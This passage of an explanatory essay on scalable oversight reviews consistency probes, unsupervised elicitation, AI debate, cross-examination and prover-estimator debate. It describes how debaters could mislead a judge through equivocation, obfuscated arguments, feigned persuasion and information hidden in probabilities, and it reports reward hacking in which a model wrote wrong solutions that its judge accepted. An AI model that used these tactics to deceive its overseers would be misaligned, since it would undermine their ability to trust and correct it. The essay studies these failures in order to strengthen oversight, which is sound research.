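Across ten datasets and five models, CCS probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. Probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7 percent. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS accuracy did not fall. This suggested that a model's activations might reveal the truth even when its answers were wrong.

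Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be consistent in this way. Suppose the questions ask whether film reviews are positive, and each prompt mentions whether someone called Alice thinks the review is positive. A probe could then have p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is 1 if Alice thinks the review is positive and 0 if she doesn't.

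- The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- Either h or 1 − h is zero, so the second term is also 0.

This probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but it reports Alice's opinion regardless of the review. The same proof works for any other way of dividing the questions into two groups.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, and training might still favour probes that track the truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts included Alice's opinion, the probes learned her opinion instead. The researchers concluded that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be truth.

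### Labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) adds a second requirement, that labels be easy to predict from one another. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of examples as true or false, and scores the labelled set D as U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D). To compute P(D), the method takes each example in turn, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that example's label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. I(D) counts logical conflicts, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true, and α sets how much predictability counts relative to conflicts.

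The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any conflict this causes, and normally keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes accepts a lower score, which helps it escape a bad start. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it has produced.

The table compares accuracy after training on ICM's labels with accuracy after training on labels from outside the model. The outside labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and individual human judgements for the third.

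| Task | ICM labels | Outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Identifying common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

These results are good evidence that coherence can bring out knowledge a model already has. But the logical checks were only part of the reason. Removing them made little difference to the results on misconceptions. In the test on replies, though, the search without them nearly always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues credit most of their success to the requirement that labels predict each other, and say the logical checks rule out such trivial solutions.

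They also built a test that ICM had to fail. The "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, and nobody told the model about this preference. ICM did no better than chance, because it could only find a concept the model already associated with good poetry. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) accounts for this dependence by proving that methods of this kind succeed when the original model already approximates well the process that generates the correct data.

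The more worrying case is when the model's most prominent concept resembles truth but isn't truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods, including CCS and a relative of ICM that takes less compute. In one test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, and nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another, a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy.

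The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues used models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, so these effects may differ in size there. Their main concern applies to models of any size. Overseers most need these methods when they have no correct answers to compare with, and without those answers a coherent set of labels based on the wrong concept looks like success.

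### Training a system to avoid conflicts

A system can be consistent and still be wrong about everything. Lin and colleagues imagine a model of the world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre. They asked models to compare many pairs of events or places and looked for loops like the one in the three answers about which bridge opened first. A model that reversed every correct answer would produce no loops. Similarly, Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is not open to a Dutch book.

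Penalising contradictions during training may not make a system more accurate. Suppose a bridge opened in 1933, and a system is penalised whenever its answers about the date conflict. It can avoid the penalty by learning the right year, but also by always saying 1931 or by saying only that the bridge is old. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass several of their checks, including negation and rewording, by answering 50 percent to every question. They warn that a model trained for consistency may learn to score well on the checks without forecasting better.

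Penalizing incoherence in training may still be worth trying. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a penalty that grows with the degree of incoherence, and cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more coherent. Because the penalty needs no correct answers, it could help on questions whose outcomes won't be known for decades. A model also can't pass a varied enough set of checks by always answering 50 percent. If exactly one of three candidates must win, giving each a 50 percent chance makes a total of 150 percent.

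Even varied checks can't catch false answers that agree with each other, so training must also compare some answers with known facts. Yuan and colleagues gave roughly equal weight to matching real outcomes, obeying the rules of probability and staying close to the original forecasts. The comparison with real outcomes penalises a forecaster that is consistently wrong or always noncommittal. An overseer can apply the same principle to the bridges by keeping some consistency checks out of training and mixing in questions about bridges with known opening dates, which would expose a system that had only learned to repeat itself.

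## Do the two sides of an AI debate really contradict each other?

A consistency checker looks for conflicts among one system's answers to related questions. In a debate, two systems give answers to the same question and argue about them in front of a judge. If exactly one of the answers is right, any evidence against one supports the other, so even a judge who knows little about the subject can make progress. But the answers can also both be wrong or both be right.

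### How the game narrows a dispute

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the two debaters, Alice and Bob, choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The game is zero-sum because one side always wins, so anything that raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount. They also considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but nobody can define honesty precisely enough to score it, and the two systems could collude by telling lies that fit together. In a zero-sum game, a debater gains by exposing the other's flaws and so has no reason to cover them up. The debates are mainly for training, and afterwards the system can answer questions without debating.

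In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can't compare every destination in the world but can decide whether two weeks is soon enough. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was enough to counter Alaska.

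A counting problem shows more exactly how narrowing helps. Suppose Alice claims there are 172 prime numbers below 1,024, and the judge can add and test whether a number is prime, one number at a time.

1. Alice says how many primes lie in each half of the range: 97 below 512 and 75 from 512 upwards. The judge checks that these add up to 172.
2. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong. Bob picks the half that he says is wrong.
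3. They repeat the process with that half. After ten halvings, a single number remains.
4. The judge tests whether that number is prime.

Bob cannot win if Alice's total is right and she tells the truth at every step. If the total is wrong, he can follow the error down to one number, which would take only twenty halvings for a range of about a million numbers. Irving and colleagues treat such results as an analogy, because most questions don't divide so neatly and human judges make mistakes.

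Bob says only that Alice's count is wrong, without offering his own, so their positions are contradictories and exactly one of them is right. "Alaska is the best choice" and "Bali is the best choice" are only contraries, since both are false if Hawaii is better. The difference would not matter with perfect play, because Bob would win by naming any better place, so Alice would have to start with the best one. But real debaters can both overlook Hawaii, and then both of their answers are wrong.

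### Four ways two answers can be related

The table shows what happens when a judge has to name a winner.

| Relation | Example | Effect of naming a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is right | Alice says the bridge opened in 1931 and Bob says 1934. It opened in 1931. | Rewards the right answer if the judge chooses well |
| Both are wrong | They give the same answers, but the bridge opened in 1933. | Rewards a wrong answer |
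| Both are right | Alice says a flood destroyed the bridge and Bob says a cracked pier did. Both contributed. | Penalises a right answer |
| They answer different readings of the question | Alice gives the year the first train crossed and Bob the year the first car did. | Penalises an answer that may be right on its own reading |

The modal test finds a conflict in the first two rows but cannot distinguish between them, and the difference matters a great deal to an overseer. Suppose both answers are wrong in 40 percent of debates and exactly one is right in the rest. If a judge picks the right answer in 80 percent of the debates that have one, the winning answer is right in only 48 percent of all debates. A win is evidence that one answer is better than its rival, but the better answer may still be wrong.

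### What a forced verdict teaches

Suppose engineers have established that neither the flood nor the cracks in the pier would have destroyed the bridge alone. Alice and Bob are then both right about the cause, though neither answer is complete. Each can admit or deny that the other's cause mattered. The table gives invented figures for Alice's chance of winning before a judge who tends to see admissions as weakness.

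| | Bob admits the flood mattered | Bob denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice admits the pier mattered | 50% | 35% |
| Alice denies it | 65% | 50% |

Whatever Bob does, Alice gains 15 percentage points by denying that the pier mattered. Bob has the same incentive to deny that the flood did. Training on these verdicts would therefore push both towards denial, although neither gains anything if both do it. Alice would end up claiming that the flood alone destroyed the bridge, and Bob that the pier alone did. Their original claims were true and compatible, but these really do conflict and are both false, so the judge would have to reward a false claim.

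A better judge would change the numbers. If Bob could produce an engineer's report and the judge penalised Alice for denying it, honesty would be the better strategy. The original rules also let the debaters choose what to argue for, so they don't have to defend rival causes. Alice could open with "the flood and the cracked pier together", which should beat either cause alone if the judge rewards the side that said "the most useful true thing", as Irving and colleagues suggest. If Bob gives the same answer, the judge can only reward the better argument for it. The debaters lose this option when an experimenter assigns one cause to each of them.

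### Questions with one right answer

Most experiments avoid the problem by using questions with two options, one of them correct. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues built nine sets of 128 such questions for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Where the original question had several options, they kept the correct one and a random wrong one. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every set. When the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, debate also led to more accurate verdicts than the judge reached alone. Without such hidden information, the results of that second comparison were mixed.

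This design makes accuracy easy to measure, but it also means that a judge who can refute one option can safely accept the other, which an overseer of real debates can't assume. A randomly chosen wrong option may also be easier to refute than the mistake a strong system would make.

Even two-option questions need careful wording. An illustration in the same paper shows a question about whether either or both of two pictured things are harmful to potatoes, with the options "left one is" and "both are". If both are harmful, then the left one is, so the options conflict only if the first means that *only* the left one is harmful.

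An early experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that an honest debater wins more often when the liar must commit to one specific rival answer. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4 percent of digits. The honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4 percent when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Because each picture had only one correct label, the experiment could not include a case where both debaters were right.

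### Debating a single answer

A debate can also be about whether a single answer is correct, with no rival answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model this way on mathematics problems. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who argued that it was wrong. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was r, the share of votes for her, and Bob's was 1 − r.

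"The final answer is correct" and "the final answer is not correct" are contradictories, so exactly one side is right. When the researchers trained the model without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and rewarding correct answers directly, even though the judge never saw the correct answers.

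Making the positions contradictory did not remove the incentive to mislead. When Alice is right, Bob scores nothing if he agrees with her and all eight votes go to her, but he scores 0.25 if he raises a false objection that wins two votes. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept him from explaining some objections clearly.

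Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, and both could win or both could lose. This suits programming, where two very different programs can both be correct, so a contest between two solutions might have no wrong side. They tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In the three pairings of models where the critic helped, it raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic's opening statement accounted for almost all the improvement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

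In the other two pairings, the judges checked solutions less often once a critic had spoken. With a critic, one judge summarised the dispute when it should have settled it, and did its own check of the solution in only 16 to 31 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 67 to 82 percent without a critic.

Both studies used tasks with a definite standard of correctness. If the proposed answer were "a flood destroyed the bridge", an honest critic could point out that it omits the cracked pier. The judge would then have to decide whether an incomplete answer counts as wrong, and neither study tested that.

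### Searching for the point in dispute

Another approach asks the two systems to work out together why they disagree. In Disagreement Resolution, a method from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two AI consultants answer a question separately and then follow these steps:

1. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the premise, step or smaller question on which they differ.
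2. Each reconsiders how confident it is in the two answers.
3. Each keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.
5. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

In the debates used for comparison, each consultant had to defend its original answer to the end. The researchers tested two pairs of consultants and two weak judges on difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly scientific and academic. They kept 620 cases in which the consultants disagreed and exactly one was right.

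| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads the consultants' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| More accurate consultant answers alone | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. Disagreement Resolution did better, but an overseer who knew which consultant was usually more accurate could have done even better by always trusting that one. Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate was 4.3 percentage points for one pair of consultants and 21.3 for the other. In a further test with the first pair, stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

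The consultants reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge nearly always accepted their shared answer. Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when the consultants agree on the wrong answer. Results for one judge, GPT-4o-mini, imply that this happened in slightly more than a third of the questions. GPT-4o, one of the consultants, adopted its partner's answer in about 86 percent of its decisions, often abandoning a correct answer.

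An agreement trap is worse for an overseer than an open dispute. The original disagreement proved that at least one answer was wrong, but an overseer who sees only the final agreement won't know this. An overseer using the method should therefore keep the original answers and treat a question that began in disagreement as less certain than one that did not.

The method also assumes that the consultants follow instructions and reason honestly. Jiang and colleagues say that both this method and debate are vulnerable to dishonest consultants. A dishonest consultant could pretend to be persuaded, or persuade an honest one to give up the right answer, and no rival would have an incentive to tell the judge.

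Looking for the crux should in principle reveal when two answers are compatible. If Alice and Bob compared their reasons, they might notice that the flood and the cracked pier were both necessary. But in this version each consultant can only keep its answer or adopt the other's, so neither can propose the combined explanation. The selection of questions also excluded cases where both consultants were wrong.

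### Statements that could both be true

In their comparison of human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues wrote the competing answers themselves. For each of 100 topics, they took a true statement from a reliable source and invented a false one of similar length and detail. No outside expert checked the statements, and in at least two of the ten pairs the paper prints, both statements could be true.

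According to one statement in the first of these pairs, the US Army and the University of Hawai'i are working on printing living tissue to treat injured soldiers; according to the other, they are working on using 3D printing to make more military equipment. In the second pair, the scientist Jacob Hanna specialises in synthetic embryo models according to one statement, and does research on genetic disorders that arise in early embryos according to the other. Both statements could be true in each pair. The invented statements may well be false, but proving the true ones does not show that they are.

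The researchers expected that debaters might end up arguing for the same position in different words, so they told each one to argue in line with a broader claim, such as that nobody has yet 3D-printed human organs. This kept the two positions distinct, but it partly replaced the dispute about the specific statements with one about the broader claims. A judge who correctly noticed that both specific statements could be true still had to choose one.

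These pairs make it harder to interpret the human judges' improvement of about 16 percentage points after debates, though they don't explain it away. Judges who had read debates were more accurate when they were confident. They chose correctly 61.3 percent of the time overall, and 74.0 percent of the time when they were at least 75 percent confident. When the researchers combined judgements into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it.

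AI judges started with more knowledge and had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which is worse than guessing. A debate that helps a person may not help an automated judge, even when the answers do compete.

### Questions with no agreed answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, staged debates on 145 subjective questions that have no answer key, most of them moral dilemmas. They first asked four models for their own views, rewording each question several times, and dropped any question on which a model's view changed with the wording. Whether two moral answers can both be true depends on disputed theories of what moral claims mean, so the researchers could measure which side persuaded the judge but not whether the judge was right.

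Before some of the debates, a model read a description of a judge who was likely to reject its view, and then chose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when they had no information about the judge. The sides that two systems defend are therefore poor evidence of whether they disagree, since they can share a view and argue for opposite answers, or hold different views and argue for the same answer.

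Models won more often when they argued for their original view. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge, also a language model, shared many of the debaters' views. On average, about 85 percent of its verdicts on a question favoured the same side, whichever models were arguing. But when another model compared individual arguments, it preferred those that went against the debater's own view, rating them clearer and more relevant.

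Speaking order also affected the verdicts, with the judge favouring the second speaker in almost every pairing when debaters spoke in turn. Forcing a choice on a question with no agreed answer could therefore train a system to guess the judge's opinions and to value speaking last. An overseer would learn more about such a dispute by asking each side which facts or values would change its answer.

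### When both debaters expect to win

Two debaters in a zero-sum game cannot both win, even if their answers are compatible. Their estimated chances of winning should therefore add up to no more than 100%, which an overseer can check without interpreting their answers. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, applied this check to ten models in 60 debates about public policy. The models privately stated their chance of winning after each of three rounds.

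The average forecast was 72.9 percent after the opening speeches, which each side wrote without seeing its opponent's, and 83.3 percent by the end. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides' final forecasts were above 75 percent. Two such forecasts total more than 150 percent when they should total 100, so at least one of them is too high by more than 25 percentage points.

Some mismatch could be reasonable, because neither side had seen the other's closing speech when it gave its last forecast. But different information cannot explain the averages. Exactly half of all debaters win, so well-calibrated forecasts must average 50 percent, however much each debater knows. Models debating copies of themselves were also too confident, and their average forecast rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When the researchers told these models that their chance was exactly 50 percent, the average started at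 50.0 percent but still rose to 57.1.

These forecasts were about winning, and a debater can expect to win with a case it doesn't believe. The models are also old, and the researchers had not trained them to debate. But this overconfidence would interfere with the original game. Irving and colleagues want a debate to end when one side sees that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. If both debaters grow more confident with every round, neither will resign, and the judge will have to decide when to end the debate.

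## Can cross-examination expose a dishonest debater?

A debate helps a judge only if each side sticks to what it has said. A dishonest debater can use a word in one sense to defend one step of an argument and in another sense to defend the next. People sometimes do this by accident, but a debater rewarded for winning has a motive to do it deliberately.

In a 2020 report, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described experiments at OpenAI in which people played the debaters and argued about physics puzzles before judges who knew less physics. The researchers wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form debates, the dishonest player could dodge a question or pretend to misunderstand it. The researchers therefore had players break their arguments into short claims and debate them one at a time. But short claims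 are often ambiguous, and dishonest players exploited this ambiguity.

### An argument that needs two meanings

Suppose Alice wants to establish a false claim, Y, and argues as follows:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.
3. So Y is true.

Alice's claim X has two readings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y, and another that implies Y but is false. No reading can make both steps correct, because Y would then be true. But if her opponent, Bob, challenges step 1, Alice says she meant the first reading, and if he challenges step 2, she says she meant the second. A judge who sees only the disputed step won't notice the change. Barnes told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that this closely resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

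In an example from Barnes and Christiano, the dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10. There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater argues that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. The first count includes 5, so the error in the argument depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes it too.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | "Two primes lie between 5 and 10" | Adding 3 and 2 to get the total |
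|---|---|---|
| 5 is included | True: 5 and 7 | Wrong, because it counts 5 twice |
| 5 is not included | False: only 7 | Correct method |

Bob could explain this mistake in a sentence or two. The physics debates were harder. One was about an iceberg floating in a tub of water with a large air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement, the volume of water it pushes aside, increases, so the tub overflows. This argument used "the iceberg" ambiguously. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the total need not, because the air no longer displaces any water. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make the water rise, but there is no such increase. "Displacement" and "weight" were also ambiguous, and players had 250 characters for each claim.

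### Questioning separate copies

Bob could ask Alice what she means, but by then she may know which reading she needs. Cross-examination lets him put the question to a copy of Alice that doesn't know. It works as follows:

1. Alice makes a claim, and the system saves a copy of her as she was at that moment.
2. The debate continues, and Bob comes to suspect that a word in the claim has changed its meaning.
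3. Outside the main debate, he asks the saved copy what the word meant. He can put the same question to several copies, which cannot communicate with one another or with the current Alice.
4. He quotes the replies to the judge if they help his case.

This is easy to arrange with language models. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the overseer can query the same model again after removing the earlier messages of the debate from its context.

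In the prime-number example, Bob asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of "greater than", "less than" and "equal to". The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Alice is now committed to that definition, so Bob attacks the claim that the range contains two primes. If the copy had included 5, he would have attacked the addition instead.

Alice's copies could instead answer at random. If each picks one of two readings with equal probability, five copies will all agree only one time in 16, and Bob can show the judge any disagreement. The copies could also refuse to answer, but Bob can then quote the refusal. Barnes and Christiano argue that Alice should not be able to build on a claim she wouldn't explain.

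Some experiments use a simpler form of commitment. Kenton and colleagues told the judge in their mathematics debates to consider only whether Alice's original answer was correct. This stops her from switching answers halfway through, but she can still use the same word with different meanings in her argument.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and Christiano also proved that cross-examination allows an idealised debate to settle harder problems. The result concerns two classes of yes-or-no problems. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question (for example, as its square), however long the computation takes. NEXP contains those whose "yes" answers have proofs, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and researchers generally believe it is larger.

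Without cross-examination, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. A computer can work out who would win by searching the possible debates one at a time and reusing the same memory for each, so it needs little more memory than it takes to store one transcript.

Cross-examination removes this limit because Alice's copies can commit her to far more than a transcript could hold. Suppose she gives a false result for a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The judge can't read the full state of the computer at any step, so Alice can describe these states vaguely and change the details when Bob challenges her. With cross-examination, Bob can respond as follows:

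1. He can ask copies of Alice for any single detail, such as the seventh digit in memory after the millionth step.
2. If the copies answer consistently, their answers amount to a complete record of the computation, although nobody has written it down.
3. Because the result is wrong, this record contains an error. Bob narrows the dispute by repeated halving, as in the count of primes below 1,024, and after 100 halvings one step remains.
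4. That step involves only a few digits, which the judge can check. If Alice now gives different digits, Bob quotes her copies.

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, since Bob has to find an error among 2¹⁰⁰ steps. It also assumes that the judge evaluates each individual step correctly, and that Bob can predict how Alice's copies would answer. Barnes and Christiano justify the last assumption by arguing that the debaters would be copies of one model and might share its internal activations. A commenter objected that two copies defending different positions may think about different things and so know different things.

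Training could also be unstable. Alice gains if her copies give matching replies that Bob can't predict, and Barnes and Christiano suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium for training to settle into. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) still consider it unclear whether debate will work when the debaters' computing power is limited.

### What the judge must still decide

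The judge still has to decide whether two replies conflict. Commenters on Barnes and Christiano's report asked what happens if one copy says "dog" and another says "canine". A program that compared the words would report a contradiction where there is none. Yes-or-no questions avoid this, but then a dishonest debater's copies could always say "yes". A questioner could counter that by randomly replacing some questions with their negations, provided the debater can't tell which version is the original.

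One commenter proposed that a debater should lose if two of its copies give different answers, but noted that the opponent could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that even honest copies would probably disagree. Honest copies can also disagree because a question is ambiguous. Asked whether the iceberg's displacement changes, one copy might say "yes", thinking of the ice, and another "no", thinking of the ice and air together. If the judge treats these answers as a contradiction, the judge rejects an honest debater even though both answers are true.

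*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* shows why such errors add up. Each additional check helps catch false claims but also gives the judge another chance to reject a true one. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a contradiction in 2 percent of an honest debater's replies and correctly finds a contradiction in 25 percent of a dishonest debater's, and the errors are independent. If a debater loses as soon as the judge finds one contradiction, five questions catch the dishonest debater 76 percent of the time and wrongly defeat the honest one 10 percent of the time. With 20 questions, those figures rise to more than 99 percent and about 33 percent. The honest debater's odds could be much worse in practice, because a dishonest opponent would choose the questions most likely to make the judge find a false contradiction.

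Missed contradictions have the opposite effect. Suppose one of Alice's copies says that the range runs "from 5 to 10" and another says "from above 5 to 10". A judge who overlooks the word "above" will let her keep both readings. Hedging could protect her too. "5 is not included" and "5 might be included" don't conflict under the modal test, so a judge who applied it strictly would find no contradiction. If training repeatedly rewarded such replies, a debater would learn to hedge whenever its opponent asked what it meant.

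A judge could reduce both problems by treating different replies as a reason to return to the earlier claim. Barnes and Christiano used a similar rule with human players, whom they couldn't copy. If a player gave an unexpected answer about an earlier claim, the players returned to that round, the player confirmed what the claim meant, and the debate resumed from there. An honest debater loses only a little time over a misunderstanding, while a dishonest one has to commit to one meaning. The rule relies on players acting in good faith, because a losing player could keep asking to go back.

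### Tests with language models

Barnes and Christiano reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several of their physics debates, but they didn't measure its effect on judges' accuracy. More recent experiments have tested parts of the idea on language models.

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a model's explanation and writes yes-or-no questions that might expose an inconsistency, along with the answers a consistent model should give. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction and a Sikh guest hands out flyers. When asked who was giving, the model chose the Sikh guest, even though it said that the Jewish guest was "giving items". The system then asked whether donating items is giving. A "yes" would contradict the model's choice.

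People rated these questions for 20 explanations, giving full marks to a question that could reveal a contradiction and came with the correct expected answer. The best version of the system was supposed to write 40 questions. Of these, 18 received full marks, and in 12 cases the system failed to produce a usable question and expected answer. The best language model working without the system's extra steps produced 60 questions, of which 23 received full marks and four were outright failures. The system's questions were therefore better when it managed to write them, though the sample was small and the comparison was between the best of many versions.

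The ratings don't show how many bad explanations the questions would expose. Villa and colleagues also warn that consistency doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, meaning it describes how the model really reached its answer.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports simulations in which one language model challenged another's answers to difficult questions. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the challenger accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. In two further tests, the answering model was told to defend a wrong answer, and the challenger rejected most of these defences.

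Honest models may also change their answers under pressure. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) describes follow-up messages that challenge a model's answer, for example by suggesting a wrong one, citing an expert, or pretending to agree while slipping in a mistake. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes methods that ask strategically unrelated questions to try to expose inconsistencies. A dishonest debater could use any of these tactics to make honest copies look inconsistent, so the judge should see the exact question with each quoted reply.

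None of these experiments tested the full method, in which debaters trained to win question each other's saved copies in front of a judge.

### False arguments without a contradiction

Cross-examination works against a debater who has to change its story. In later debates, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often avoid changing its story by using an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a mistake that neither side can locate.

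For example, Alice might claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. Fast tests can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and both debaters may be unable to find them. Alice divides the possible values of the smallest factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he picks a range at random, Alice divides it into ten again. After six rounds, the chance that he has picked the range containing the factor every time is one in a million.

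Questioning Alice's copies doesn't help, because each says there is no factor in the range and they all use words in the same sense. Her ten claims together contradict the fact that the number isn't prime, but Bob can't tell from this which claim to attack. Alice can also say that the proof behind Bob's test must contain a mistake she can't find. The judge then faces two long arguments, and each side says the other's contains an error somewhere.

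Here, the judge might see that checking the proof of the test is much easier than finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments about physics would be harder to recognise. The evidence for obfuscation is limited. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as showing that obfuscation emerged naturally in experiments, but Barnes told Filan that her team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do it in general.

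One solution is to make Alice write out every step of her argument. Bob then points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, also call this cross-examination, although Bob doesn't question any copies. They prove that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a circuit with about a million gates, that is 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate Bob disputes, and three for its output and two inputs. Alice can no longer hide a factor among untested numbers, because she would have to write out a test of each one. But an honest debater also has to write out its whole argument, which may be far too long.

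Alice can also mislead the judge without making any detectable mistake. In the 2023 version of this method for uncertain judgements, she gives a probability at each step, such as a 75 percent chance that a reviewer would find a serious flaw in a study. She loses if Bob disputes a figure and the judge finds it off by more than a small tolerance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that she can shift her figures within the tolerance to convey information about something the judge never asked about. The amount she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the verdict is right and every figure is within the tolerance. The paper proposes an extra check for discrepancies that persist across several rounds. This check leaves less room for such shifts, but it gives the judge more work and doesn't guarantee that the transcript contains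 no hidden information.

### Estimating instead of finding the error

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob only has to give reasonable probabilities for where the mistake in an obfuscated argument might be, instead of having to find it.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
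2. Alice divides her argument into smaller claims, and Bob assigns probabilities to those.
3. Alice scores points if Bob's new probabilities don't fit his earlier one and she correctly predicted whether the earlier one was too high or too low. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses points.
4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for that claim.
5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and Alice gains or loses points by comparison with Bob's final probability.

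In the factor example, Bob can say that each of Alice's ten claims has a 90 percent chance of being true and that exactly one is false. Suppose Alice picks a claim and says that 90 percent is too low, and the judge can immediately check whether the claim is true. She gains 0.1 points if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. If she knows no more than Bob about where the factor is, her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, even though Bob never finds the mistake in her argument.

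An honest Alice now has a harder task, because Bob can cast doubt on her whole argument by assigning slightly too low probabilities to many true claims. The method therefore needs her argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A lower ρ is better.

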